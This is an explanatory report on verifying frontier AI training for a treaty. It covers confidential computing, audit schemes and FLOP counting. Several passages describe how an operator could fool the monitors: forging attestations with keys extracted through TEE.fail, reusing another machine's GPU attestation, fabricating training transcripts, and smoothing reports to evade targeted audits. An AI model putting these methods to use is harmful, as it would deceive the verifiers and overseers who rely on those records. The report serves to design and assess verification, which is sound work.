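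Confidential computing on the H100 initially covered one GPU at a time, which made it useless for large training runs. Blackwell raised the limit to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink fabric. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the rack was in production by June 2026 and names eleven cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure. NVIDIA has thus built the NVLink encryption that an outside maker of monitors could not have added.

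A frontier run still needs far more accelerators than one rack holds. The example developer's 100,000 accelerators would form 12,500 protected groups on eight-GPU Blackwell servers, or about 1,400 on Vera Rubin racks, and the groups would have to exchange gradients securely. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), NVIDIA presented a way to link several machines. According to the talk's description, attesting even dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system is a challenge.

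### What confidential training costs

NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed, but that figure is for inference, or running a finished model to answer queries. Its tests on Blackwell Ultra GPUs found losses of 1 to 7.5 percent, depending on the length of the queries and how many the system handled at once.

Confidential computing slows training more, because the GPUs exchange far more data. The best independent figures are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai. They ran the same jobs on the same server of eight B200s with confidential computing on and off. An earlier study by Lee and colleagues used four GPUs and found much larger performance losses.

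| Measured by | Work | Effect of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Inference, 397-billion-weight model | 1 to 7.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference, well-tuned software | About 1 to 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit | Each step takes 13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training a 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | Each step takes 11% longer |
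| Asad and Grunseid | Training a 41-billion-weight model, 8-bit | Each step takes 24% longer |
| Lee and colleagues | Training on four GPUs, default settings | Each step takes 8.7 times as long on average |
| Lee and colleagues | Training GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, after tuning | Each step takes 3 times as long |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire slowdown in training to encrypted communication between GPUs. The arithmetic ran at almost full speed, and power use did not rise. The 8-bit run slowed more because communication took up a larger share of each step.

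Lee and colleagues attribute their much larger slowdowns to the same cause. The GPUs in their tests passed pieces of the gradients around a ring. At every hop, the sender encrypted a piece and the receiver decrypted and checked it, so adding GPUs added rounds of encryption. Before tuning, GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, took 41.6 times as long per step as it did without protection. Sending fewer, larger batches of gradients reduced that to three times as long. On Blackwell, encryption reduces NVLink bandwidth by only 11 to 18 percent, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The Blackwell figures are the better guide to machines now in use.

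A 13 percent slowdown would extend the example run's time to reach 10^26 FLOP from 29 days to about 33. That slowdown is well over the 5 percent extra cost that Petrie and Aarne thought developers would accept under regulation, so confidential training on Blackwell would need stronger political backing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims near-native performance across a Vera Rubin rack, but this is a sales claim that needs support from independent training measurements.

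The Blackwell figures also exclude traffic between servers. In confidential mode, a B200 can't exchange data directly with a NIC, so the data has to travel from the GPU to the main processor, across the network to another main processor, and on to the other GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path between processor and GPU, a tenth of what an 800-gigabit NIC can carry. They did not test training across several servers, which this detour could slow far more than NVLink encryption does.

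### The operator is now the suspect

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a product meant to protect the owners of models and data. The model's owner fears that the company running the servers will steal the weights, and the data's owner fears both that company and the model's owner. The design therefore treats the server's operating system and the cloud provider as untrusted and gives them no access to the decrypted model or data.

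In the example run, the developer owns the model and runs the servers. The encryption might still stop an outside thief, but the verifier needs evidence the developer can't falsify.

Even a genuine attestation shows only which software the chips loaded, not what that software then did. A training program has the same hash whether it runs for 28 days or 35. If the program reads its settings from a separate file, the developer could also raise chip utilization from 40 to 50 percent without changing the hash.

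To learn anything from the hash, the verifier also has to know what the software is. Commercial customers know this because they wrote or chose the software themselves. But a developer's training code contains the architecture and methods that the developer wants to hide from the verifier.

Some chips may never report, because the operator can leave confidential computing off and a GPU works normally without it. If 80,000 of the example developer's accelerators produce valid attestations, the other 20,000 could still be training something else. A verifier would need a register of all the chips and a rule requiring regular reports from each one. It would also need a policy on missing reports, because the operator can stop a protected job at any time, and NVIDIA says its design does not prevent this.

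Rival governments would also object to having to trust the chipmakers. In 2025 the security company Census Labs tested attestation on Nvidia H100s paired with Intel processors in Google's cloud. The basic checks worked, but Census Labs' *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* reports that outsiders can't independently verify the firmware that the whole chain of trust depends on, and that the way the processors' reports are signed concentrates trust in the vendors. A Chinese verifier checking an American developer would therefore have to trust two American companies, Nvidia and Intel.

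### Using trusted software to record the run

The two sides could avoid some of these limits by attesting a recorder instead of the developer's secret training program. They could agree on the recorder, review its source code together, and have it log what the training program does. The verifier would then need to recognise only the recorder's hash. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have both developed similar tools, which use secure hardware to sign a record of the code and data that went into a model.

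The GPU driver would be a natural place for a recorder that counts computation, since it already runs inside the confidential virtual machine and passes commands to the GPU. Such a recorder could be ready much sooner than a new chip. But it would share a machine with the developer's own code, so a bug in the recorder might let that code alter the log. Attestation would not reveal the alteration, because the recorder's hash would still be correct. NVIDIA likewise warns its customers that confidential computing verifies which software is running but does not repair its flaws.

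Petrie and Aarne suggest how such software might support promises about future use as well as records of past use. Modified firmware could require a chip to receive occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep working. The regulator would renew the authorisation only after receiving evidence that recent use had followed the rule. This would need no new hardware, but it would depend on the limited physical security of existing chips.

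An older design from the chip company Graphcore shows how attestation could cover more of the computation. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2022) describes experimental extensions that Graphcore and Microsoft built into the GC200, an accelerator with 1,472 small cores. The paper calls the prototype the first AI accelerator to support confidential computing. The extensions took up less than 1 percent of the chip, slowed training by less than 5 percent and did not need a TEE in the main processor.

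Graphcore's compiler fixes the entire flow of the computation in advance, including what each core will do and when data will move, whereas on a GPU the server's software continues to direct the work as it runs. Parties who distrusted each other could therefore all review the same training script, compile it separately and check that they got the same program. This would be difficult under a treaty because every party would have to read the script. An attacker could also have targeted the prototype's physical connections, because it kept its secret key on a separate chip and did not encrypt the links between accelerators. Vaswani and colleagues expected later generations to fix both problems.

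### Confidential mode also shuts out monitors

Confidential computing blocks outside access to GPU memory, so a developer would have to choose between encrypting its work and letting a separate monitoring device, such as the NIC that Petrie and Aarne prefer, inspect it. Petrie and Aarne noted this block in April 2025, and it was still in place on Blackwell in June 2026, when Asad and Grunseid published their tests.

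Confidential mode removes other sources of information. NVIDIA disables the tools that trace individual programs on the GPU and restricts precise timers, because both could leak secrets. Power readings remain available, and Asad and Grunseid used them in their tests.

The restriction on memory access may not last. A new standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), lets a confidential virtual machine accept a GPU or a NIC as a trusted device and exchange encrypted data with it directly. The hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. Petrie and Aarne thought NVIDIA might have to open up memory access anyway, to make confidential computing efficient across many servers. But NVIDIA could open it only to its own NICs. Under a treaty, the virtual machine would have to accept the agreed monitor, and the verifier could make this a condition of approving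 the software.

### Physical attacks on the processors

Everything so far assumes that the TEE is secure. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD processors. All three require physical access to the server, which outside hackers rarely have but the owner always has.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
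| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Access to protected memory, including Intel attestation keys |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Intel attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and a way to pass NVIDIA's attestation without protection |

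SGX is an older Intel TEE that isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The costs for the first two attacks come from eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on the processors that NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had priced such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts that a hobbyist could use.

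Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server and could use it to sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection. They passed the GPU check without breaking the GPU, by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own while running their GPU work unprotected. In the example, the developer might use the same trick to submit reports from accelerators running a permitted job in place of reports from accelerators running a forbidden one.

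Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* covers a standard from the company OPAQUE that releases a model's weights only to hardware with a valid attestation. The article explains that a verifier would struggle to notice if someone had extracted a processor's key, because signatures made with that key look the same as the processor's own.

A stolen key's usefulness to a cheat depends on the verifier's records. If the verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, the cheat might be able to use one key to vouch for any number of imaginary servers. If it has registered every processor in advance, the cheat can use each key to impersonate only the server it came from. Falsifying a tenth of the example run, or 10,000 accelerators, would then mean attacking 1,250 eight-GPU servers. That is a lot of tampering to keep secret, but it may not take much labour.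 Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. Even if preparation raised that to an hour per server, ten people could finish in about three working weeks.

The manufacturers don't consider these physical attacks their problem to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that they are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer in response to Battering RAM. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects that these products are supposed to guard against physical access. The manufacturers' documents do exclude it, but a treaty can't, so Schneier's standard is the right one for this purpose.

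AMD has been more willing to act when a firmware update would help. In December 2025 it began releasing fixes for another attack that requires physical access, even though it considered that attack out of scope too (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). No such update is available for TEE.fail. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not currently realistic.

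Some users of TEEs now check that a processor is in a known, secure data centre before trusting it, and *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded sites resist these attacks better. Guarded sites help a bank that rents servers from a cloud company. In the example, though, the guards work for the developer, so the verifier would need its own inspectors on site or a tamper-protected enclosure around each server.

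Attacks published in 2026 do not require a visit to the server. One, called Fabricked, gives a malicious operator full access to the memory of confidential virtual machines on AMD processors and can forge their attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, it succeeds every time and needs no physical access, so an operator could presumably use it on thousands of servers at once. A less powerful attack, TDXRay, from researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, lets an operator infer some of the data inside Intel's confidential virtual machines. Intel responds in *TDXRay* (2026) that careful programming can prevent the leak.

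### How ready the technology is for a treaty

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 grades 20 governance mechanisms on a four-step scale, from currently deployable to speculative. TEEs for attesting AI workloads get the third grade, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. The main reason given is that GPU confidential computing did not support work across several GPUs, while frontier runs need thousands. Blackwell already supported this when the taxonomy was published, and Vera Rubin has since raised the limit to a rack.

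The taxonomy's other reasons have held up better. Ansari cites an earlier assessment that a cloud provider can't verify a workload in detail without looking at the customer's code or data. TEEs can leak secrets through their timing and power use, and researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX. The encryption algorithms are also built into the chip's circuits, so if one becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the hardware.

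The grade therefore still seems right, though the main obstacle has shifted from scale to protection against the machine's owner. NVIDIA is solving the first because its customers will pay for it, but they have much less reason to pay for the second. Ansari considers current TEEs better suited to small, bounded tasks than to attesting a full frontier run. One such task is rerunning samples of a declared computation on a few servers that both sides guard, where the developer would have no chance to attach anything to the hardware.

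## Establishing which computation was run

A monitor collects blocks of numbers, instructions to the chip and packets on a network. None of this is labelled as training, let alone as a certain number of FLOP. Even when the developer describes the job, checking that a cluster's network traffic came only from that job is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Most proposals therefore require the developer to commit to a detailed account of the computation. The monitor or an auditor then reruns parts of the computation to check whether they give the recorded results.

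### Snapshots of memory

Shavit's scheme requires little work during the run. At random moments, firmware on the chip briefly pauses the run, copies the weights from HBM to the developer's own storage and computes a hash of them. The moments are random because the developer could otherwise swap in harmless weights beforehand. The firmware stores the hash on the chip, in memory that only it can write to, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, so that the verifier has a commitment to the weights.

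Shavit's calculations assume an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. In the example run, 100,000 chips would produce about 280,000 snapshots in 28 days. If 20,000 of the chips secretly spent the whole time on a second job, about 56,000 of the snapshots would come from it, and the developer would have to explain any that an inspector chose. Because snapshots sample the chip's time, they can expose work that the developer left out of its records.

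The developer explains a snapshot by supplying a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). Rerunning the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original run, so the auditor picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps between each pair and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Shavit would do this on a small cluster that both sides trust, cut off from any network so that the transcript can't leak.

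The developer might invent a transcript, however. It could pass off a snapshot as the random starting weights of a run that had barely begun, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would rule out both tricks by requiring every run to start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed. The developer could also have to commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know which weights the snapshots will capture. But this commitment doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during the run.

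Shavit left open whether any method could reliably detect a forged transcript, especially one from a state willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run. Baker and colleagues still listed the problem as unsolved in 2025. A snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit also can't prove a violation. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs that reach twice the threshold. To catch a run by the time it reaches 10^26 FLOP, the verifier would have to start investigating at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which the example developer would legally pass in its third week.

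### Declaring the computation

Petrie and Aarne propose keeping a continuous record, the compute graph, instead of taking occasional snapshots. Every block of data in the graph must have an origin, so the monitor can trace a finished model back through all the computation that contributed to it.

In a static declaration, the developer submits the whole graph before the run. The monitor can check the graph against the rule before the first operation, then check that the accelerators follow the graph. Existing software, including the PyTorch programming framework and NVIDIA's CUDA, can already record such graphs for some jobs. The method suits a dense neural network, which performs the same sequence of operations whatever data it receives.

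The developer of a mixture-of-experts model cannot declare in advance the traffic that the monitor is supposed to match. Some of the model's layers contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The routing depends on the text and on the router's own weights, which change throughout training. Nobody knows beforehand which expert will process which piece of text, so nobody knows which accelerators will exchange data or how large each expert's multiplications will be. The developer could still declare the total FLOP in advance, because in the usual design each piece of text goes to a fixed number of experts.

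With a dynamic declaration, the developer declares each operation as it happens. This accommodates the router's choices because the log contains only the path the computation took. Dynamic declaration also avoids a theoretical limit on static checking, which is that no general method can determine every program's behavior from its code. However, the monitor learns of a forbidden operation only when it is already under way. The monitor also has to keep up with chips that start new work before finishing the old, and a badly timed check could miss a change to the data. In a large cluster, the combined log soon becomes too large for any single monitor to handle.

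A restricted programming framework would make checking easier still. Developers could reach the accelerators only through an agreed software library. The library might leave out data-dependent loops, or it might require developers to enter the model's size. Rules built into the library would cause no false alarms. But developers would have to rewrite their code, and a new training method might have to wait for the treaty parties to approve the functions it needed. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting PyTorch to save time, but warn that it wasn't designed to withstand attack. For a frontier developer, dynamic declaration looks the most realistic of these options, perhaps with static graphs for the parts of the model that never vary.

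A declaration in any form is an unverified claim. If the accelerator can be trusted to carry out its instructions, the monitor can check the declaration against those instructions. Otherwise, the monitor has to redo some of the arithmetic.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a fraction p of the records is false. One randomly chosen check misses the fraud with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore:

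P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks catch the fraud with 96 percent probability. If one in 20 is false, 63 checks give the same probability. The total number of records barely matters. The example run involves roughly 9 × 10^13 multiplications of large matrices, and 3,200 checks would catch fraud in it about as reliably as in a run a thousand times smaller.

The formula assumes that the developer commits to its records before learning which ones the auditor will check, and that every false record fails its check. Even then, the auditor is very unlikely to catch a single false record among trillions. That is tolerable for a limit on total FLOP, which a developer can break only by doing a lot of extra computation. It is much less tolerable for a ban on certain training data, because a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in a model.

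The chance that a check will catch a false log also depends on how much of the computation each record covers. Suppose a developer secretly gives every rack a quarter more training examples per cycle than it declares. If each record covers one multiplication, the records of all the declared multiplications are true and will pass. The only false records are those of the additions that mix the undeclared examples' gradients into the total, and these are a tiny share of the log. If each record covers a whole weight update, from the examples to the finished gradient, every record is false and a single check exposes the fraud, but that check takes far more computation.

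### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

There is a cheaper way to check a matrix multiplication than repeating it. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in the 1970s. Suppose that an accelerator claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If the claim is true, the two answers agree:

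A(Br) = Cr

To check a claimed matrix product C = AB, a verifier can choose a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results will probably differ. With exact arithmetic and random numbers from a large enough range, the chance of missing an error is negligible. For n × n matrices, ordinary multiplication takes about 2n³ operations and the test about 6n², or 3/n as many.

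Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh applied Freivalds' test to neural networks in *Slalom* (2018). A protected program on an Intel processor sent matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU and used the test to check the results. Slalom converted the network's numbers to integers so that the comparison would be exact. It ran trained models, whose weights are fixed, so it could do part of each test in advance. That shortcut doesn't work during training because the weights change at every update.

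For a monitor, fetching the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. Multiplying two square matrices 8,192 numbers wide, a plausible size for a large model, takes 1.1 × 10^12 operations, or about 1.1 milliseconds on an accelerator that performs 10^15 per second. Freivalds' test can check the product with about 1/2,700 as many operations, but the monitor has to read all three matrices, which come to 0.4 GB at two bytes per number. Reading them over a 128 GB per second PCIe connection would take about 6 milliseconds, because the 128 GB counts both directions, so the monitor would fall behind even if nothing else used the connection.

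The gap between computing time and reading time is wider on newer chips. A Rubin GPU could finish the same matrix product in about 0.06 milliseconds at its 8-bit rate, but reading the matrices over its 0.45 TB per second of outside bandwidth would take seven times as long, even at one byte per number. A monitor under the HBM stack could read the three matrices much faster, in 0.13 milliseconds at the H100's 3 TB per second, but a monitor any further out could only check a sample.

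| Way to check one product | Operations | Data to read | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the multiplication | 1.1 × 10^12 | 0.4 GB | Any wrong entry |
| Freivalds' test | 4 × 10^8 | 0.4 GB | Almost certainly any wrong entry, if the arithmetic is exact |
| Recompute one random entry | 16,000 | 32 KB, plus the entry | An error in that entry only |

Recomputing a random entry of the product requires one row of A and one column of B. Checking random entries takes the least computation of any way to catch an accelerator that reports mostly invented results, but it would almost never catch a single altered entry among the product's 67 million.

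### How powerful the monitor has to be

Petrie and Aarne want the monitor to be able to recheck the work of one of a Blackwell chip's streaming multiprocessors, the repeated units that do its arithmetic. They count 192 units, so the monitor would need 1/192 of the chip's computing power. That count matches the full version of GB202, NVIDIA's largest Blackwell graphics die, but the B200, the relevant data-centre product, runs with 148. The whole chip performs about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so the monitor would need to perform 1.2 × 10^13 per second if there were 192 units, and 1.5 × 10^13 with the correct count of 148.

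That is a lot for a device that outsiders are supposed to be able to audit. It is close to the ordinary 32-bit speed of the V100, NVIDIA's flagship data-centre chip of 2017, and about 100,000 times the speed of a simple single-core security processor. The arithmetic hardware can be simple, though. About 6,000 to 8,000 identical multiply-and-add circuits running at a billion cycles per second would be enough, and an inspector could study one and then check that the rest match. Petrie and Aarne make a similar argument for field-programmable gate arrays, chips with a uniform structure that users configure after manufacture. The memory system that feeds the circuits and the logic that decides what to check would be harder to audit. A sensible design would keep the signing key and the comparison of results in a small separate core.

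The target is also higher than a FLOP limit requires. A processor that performs 10^10 operations per second, less than a thousandth of the target, would take 110 seconds to repeat one of the 8,192-wide products in full. It could repeat about 22,000 of them over the 28-day example run, as could every other accelerator's monitor. Each monitor would need room for 0.4 GB of matrices and a way to copy them before the accelerator overwrote them.

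Pausing the accelerator for a few milliseconds would give the monitor time to work. If all 100,000 accelerators paused together, this would lengthen the run by less than 0.01 percent. If each paused on its own schedule, at least one would be paused at almost any moment, and the others would often have to wait for it.

A faster monitor is worth having when even a small amount of forbidden computation would break a rule. With 1/192 of the chip's computing power, it could repeat about 1.3 percent of the chip's work if the chip ran at 40 percent utilization.

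### Why an honest rerun gives different numbers

Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of circuits, and different GPU models combine the pieces in different orders. Over many training steps the small differences accumulate, so an honest rerun can produce weights whose hash doesn't match the recorded one.

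*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic program gives the same result each time it runs on the same machine, and common software can already ensure this. A reproducible program gives exactly the same result, to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware. Reproducibility requires more than fixing the order of operations. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, and some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. Random number generators also differ between manufacturers, even when they start from the same seed.

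Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn wrote a library that fixes all of these choices. It adds numbers in the same order on all hardware, and each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence. They also fixed the order of the training data, so that it doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. Then they trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 48 H100s for about 28 days. Anyone can rerun one of its 80,957 steps on a single ordinary machine and compare the result bit for bit. The run stopped and restarted several times, and whenever it repeated steps after a restart, the team could compare the new hashes with the earlier ones.

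Reproducibility seems to slow training a lot. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run took 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about 3 percent of what 48 H100s could have done in that time at 10^15 FLOP per second each. The example assumed 40 percent. Reproducibility may not explain the whole difference, since small research runs often use their chips poorly, but a frontier developer would not accept utilization anywhere near 3 percent.

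The auditor can reduce this overhead by using the same type of chip and software as the developer, so that ordinary determinism is enough, or by accepting results that are close but not identical. A third possibility is to imitate the accelerator's rounding. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a program called Hawkeye that exactly reproduces the matrix products of NVIDIA's GPUs on an ordinary CPU. An openly designed monitor might be able to do the same.

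### Three training audits from 2026

Three research groups tested complete audits in 2026. All three designed them for commercial fine-tuning, where a customer pays a company to adapt an existing model and wants to check that the company did it properly. The company, like the developer in the example, might cut corners or tamper with the training. In each system, the company commits to its records during or after training, and an auditor then reruns a sample of the training.

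*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) accepts training results that differ from an auditor's by no more than rounding could explain. To set this limit, the researchers ran honest training on ten types of GPU, measured how far the gradients differed, and applied a safety factor of three. During an audit, a committee repeats a stretch of training and calculates gradients from its own final weights and from the company's. The company fails if the difference between these gradients exceeds the limit.

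The boundary clearly separated honest work from cheating. In one test, the company skipped every tenth declared group of examples. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, the differences averaged about 39,000 times the boundary. The developer that secretly adds a quarter more examples is doing the reverse, and its gradients should stand out just as clearly. Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the boundary and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers while staying inside it. The attack succeeded 86 percent of the time without a check and never with OVIG. An older check, which compares only the overall distance between two sets of weights, let all of these attacks through when the auditor repeated 2,000 steps at a time.

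That perfect record applies only to the stretches that the committee reruns. OVIG's cost estimate assumes the committee reruns 5 percent of them, so a company that cheats in one stretch has a 95 percent chance of escaping detection. Su and colleagues propose a deposit that a cheating company would forfeit, but a government racing for a strategic advantage would hardly care about losing the deposit.

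*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, the closest of the three to a confidential monitor. AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. The company records the data that crosses the edges of each block and sends the customer only hashes of it. Later, the customer picks some blocks, and a TEE on the company's servers recomputes them and reports whether they match. The customer never sees the weights. A block is also small enough to fit in the TEE's memory, unlike a whole large model.

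AFTUNE is more likely to catch cheating that requires falsifying more blocks. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5 percent of blocks would have an 87 percent chance of catching a company that skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the company instead altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half of all blocks might have only a 50 percent chance of catching it. They also found that bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in AI, is too coarse for checking a finished model's answers, because harmful changes can be as small as the rounding errors, but that in training the changes an attacker needed were still far larger than those errors.

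Xia and colleagues' ReplayAudit requires replayed training steps to match the originals exactly, using the same type of GPU and the same software. It trains only small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, which is a common way to save memory. In one 100-step run of a 7-billion-weight model, the researchers planted a false report of the model's error, a false report of the size of a weight update, and a skipped update. A random audit of ten steps caught the false update size and then stopped. Targeted checks caught the other two. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, replay reproduced all 2,100 steps exactly.

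ReplayAudit also tests whether audits go faster when they concentrate on steps where the reported error or update size looks unusual. Compared with random checks, this cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests where the company had raised the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of updates. When the company skipped updates instead, most of the unusual-looking steps were genuine, and the audit took 38 percent longer than with random checks. The savings relied on knowing in advance how many steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A state that knew the method could also smooth its reports so that false steps didn't look unusual, so a treaty monitor should keep most of its checks random.

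| Audit | Largest language model | Added cost | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | 4 billion weights, of which training changed 25 million in the cost test | 14.3% more computation, with 5% of the run checked | Weights, training data and settings |
| AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues) | 14 billion weights | Training takes 11 to 28% longer at 14 billion, 18 to 36% at 8 billion | Hashes and the verdict; the customer already has the data and settings |
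| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | 14 billion weights, with training limited to small added matrices | Training takes 13 to 50% longer at 7 billion | Weights, checkpoints and training data |

Nearly all of ReplayAudit's overhead comes from making the GPU work deterministically, while hashing and recording add less than 1 percent. Most of AFTUNE's overhead comes from hashing, which delays the GPU. Every figure in the table is well above the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne thought developers would accept under regulation, except that OVIG's overhead falls to about 3 percent if the committee checks only 1 percent of the run.

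None of the three schemes would keep a developer's secrets under a treaty. OVIG and ReplayAudit reveal nearly everything to the auditor. AFTUNE hides the weights, but it is designed for checks by a customer who supplied the training data and settings, which a rival government must not learn. AFTUNE also assumes that nobody can break the TEE, but the company keeps it on its own premises, where attacks such as TEE.fail are possible. So the replay would have to take place inside a protected monitor or on a jointly guarded cluster. Zero-knowledge proofs would let the developer prove the result without showing anyone the data, but they are still far too slow for models of this size.

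### The distance to a frontier run

The example run would use about 25,000 times as many FLOP as OPEN-1B, by far the largest of these experiments. ReplayAudit's 2,100 exactly repeated steps add up to little more than two hours of training, on models that fit in one GPU's memory. The example run would take 67 million accelerator-hours.

Some of this distance matters less than it seems, because the number of checks doesn't grow with the run, although the compute each check needs does. If the example developer makes 100,000 weight updates, each takes nearly 10^21 FLOP. One 72-accelerator rack at 40 percent use would need over nine hours to repeat a single update. In 25 days it could repeat 63, enough to catch a developer that had falsified one update in 20. Repeating 3,200 updates would take 3.2 percent of the run's compute. AFTUNE's smaller blocks would reduce the compute each check needs,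 but they would bring back the problem of false records that are a tiny share of the log.

Storage is a more immediate obstacle. For the 14-billion-weight model, AFTUNE stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. At the lower rate, a billion examples would need about 87 million GB, and a frontier model is much larger. The auditor could choose blocks during the run and let the developer delete the rest. But Jin and colleagues warn that a developer who can watch the auditor may learn which blocks are unlikely to be checked.

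These tests also leave out the methods of frontier training. The three audits covered fine-tuning on fixed data, and OPEN-1B covered ordinary pretraining of a dense model. None replayed reinforcement learning, in which the auditor would have to reproduce the model's own answers as well as the updates based on them. None replayed a large language model with mixture-of-experts routing either. In such a model, a rounding difference could make the router choose a different expert, which would turn a tiny discrepancy into a large one.

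## Turning the record into a verdict on the rule

Even with an accurate record of what each accelerator did, a monitor has to work out whether the run as a whole broke the rule. For a limit on training compute, this means adding up the FLOP from 100,000 accelerators that constantly pass results to one another. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to do this in enough detail for outsiders to check the arithmetic. Rules about the kind of training are harder to apply because the monitor has to recognise forbidden work from its general appearance and will sometimes be wrong.

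### Counting FLOP across many chips

Petrie and Aarne set out to count all the FLOP that could have influenced a given piece of data, such as the finished weights. Each accelerator's interlock keeps a log of every source of computation behind the data it now holds, with a separate count for each source. The method has four steps:

1. The operator turns each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then turns it on again.
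2. The interlock creates a new session identity for the accelerator and sets its FLOP counter to zero.
3. The counter rises as the accelerator works. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock sends its entire log ahead of the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The sum of the entries is the compute used to produce the data. Petrie and Aarne show with an example why the interlock can't keep only a running total. Accelerator A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to accelerator B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. B reports a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two have done only 3,000 between them. With separate entries, B's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A has already counted its own 2,000, so it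 adds only B's 1,000 and gets 3,000.

Keeping only the higher of two running totals would cause the opposite error, an undercount. If A and B worked independently and both sent their results to a third accelerator, its total would include A's 2,000 but omit B's 1,000.

Computer scientists already use this structure to keep copies of data consistent across many machines. *Efficient Synchronization of State-based CRDTs* (2018) calls it a grow-only counter. Each source's count can only rise, so the higher of two counts from the same source is always the later one, and messages can arrive twice or out of order without making the total wrong. An interlock's log may be out of date about distant accelerators, but work missing from the log can't have influenced the data the interlock holds.

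When a message is long, the accelerator could do more work after the log has been sent and still affect the end of the message. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance for this work to the count in advance and stop the message if the accelerator exceeded the allowance. Sending 1 GB over an 800-gigabit-per-second link takes 10 milliseconds, during which an example accelerator can do at most 10^13 FLOP. Across the whole cluster, the allowance overstates the total by only a hundred-millionth of the 10^26 limit.

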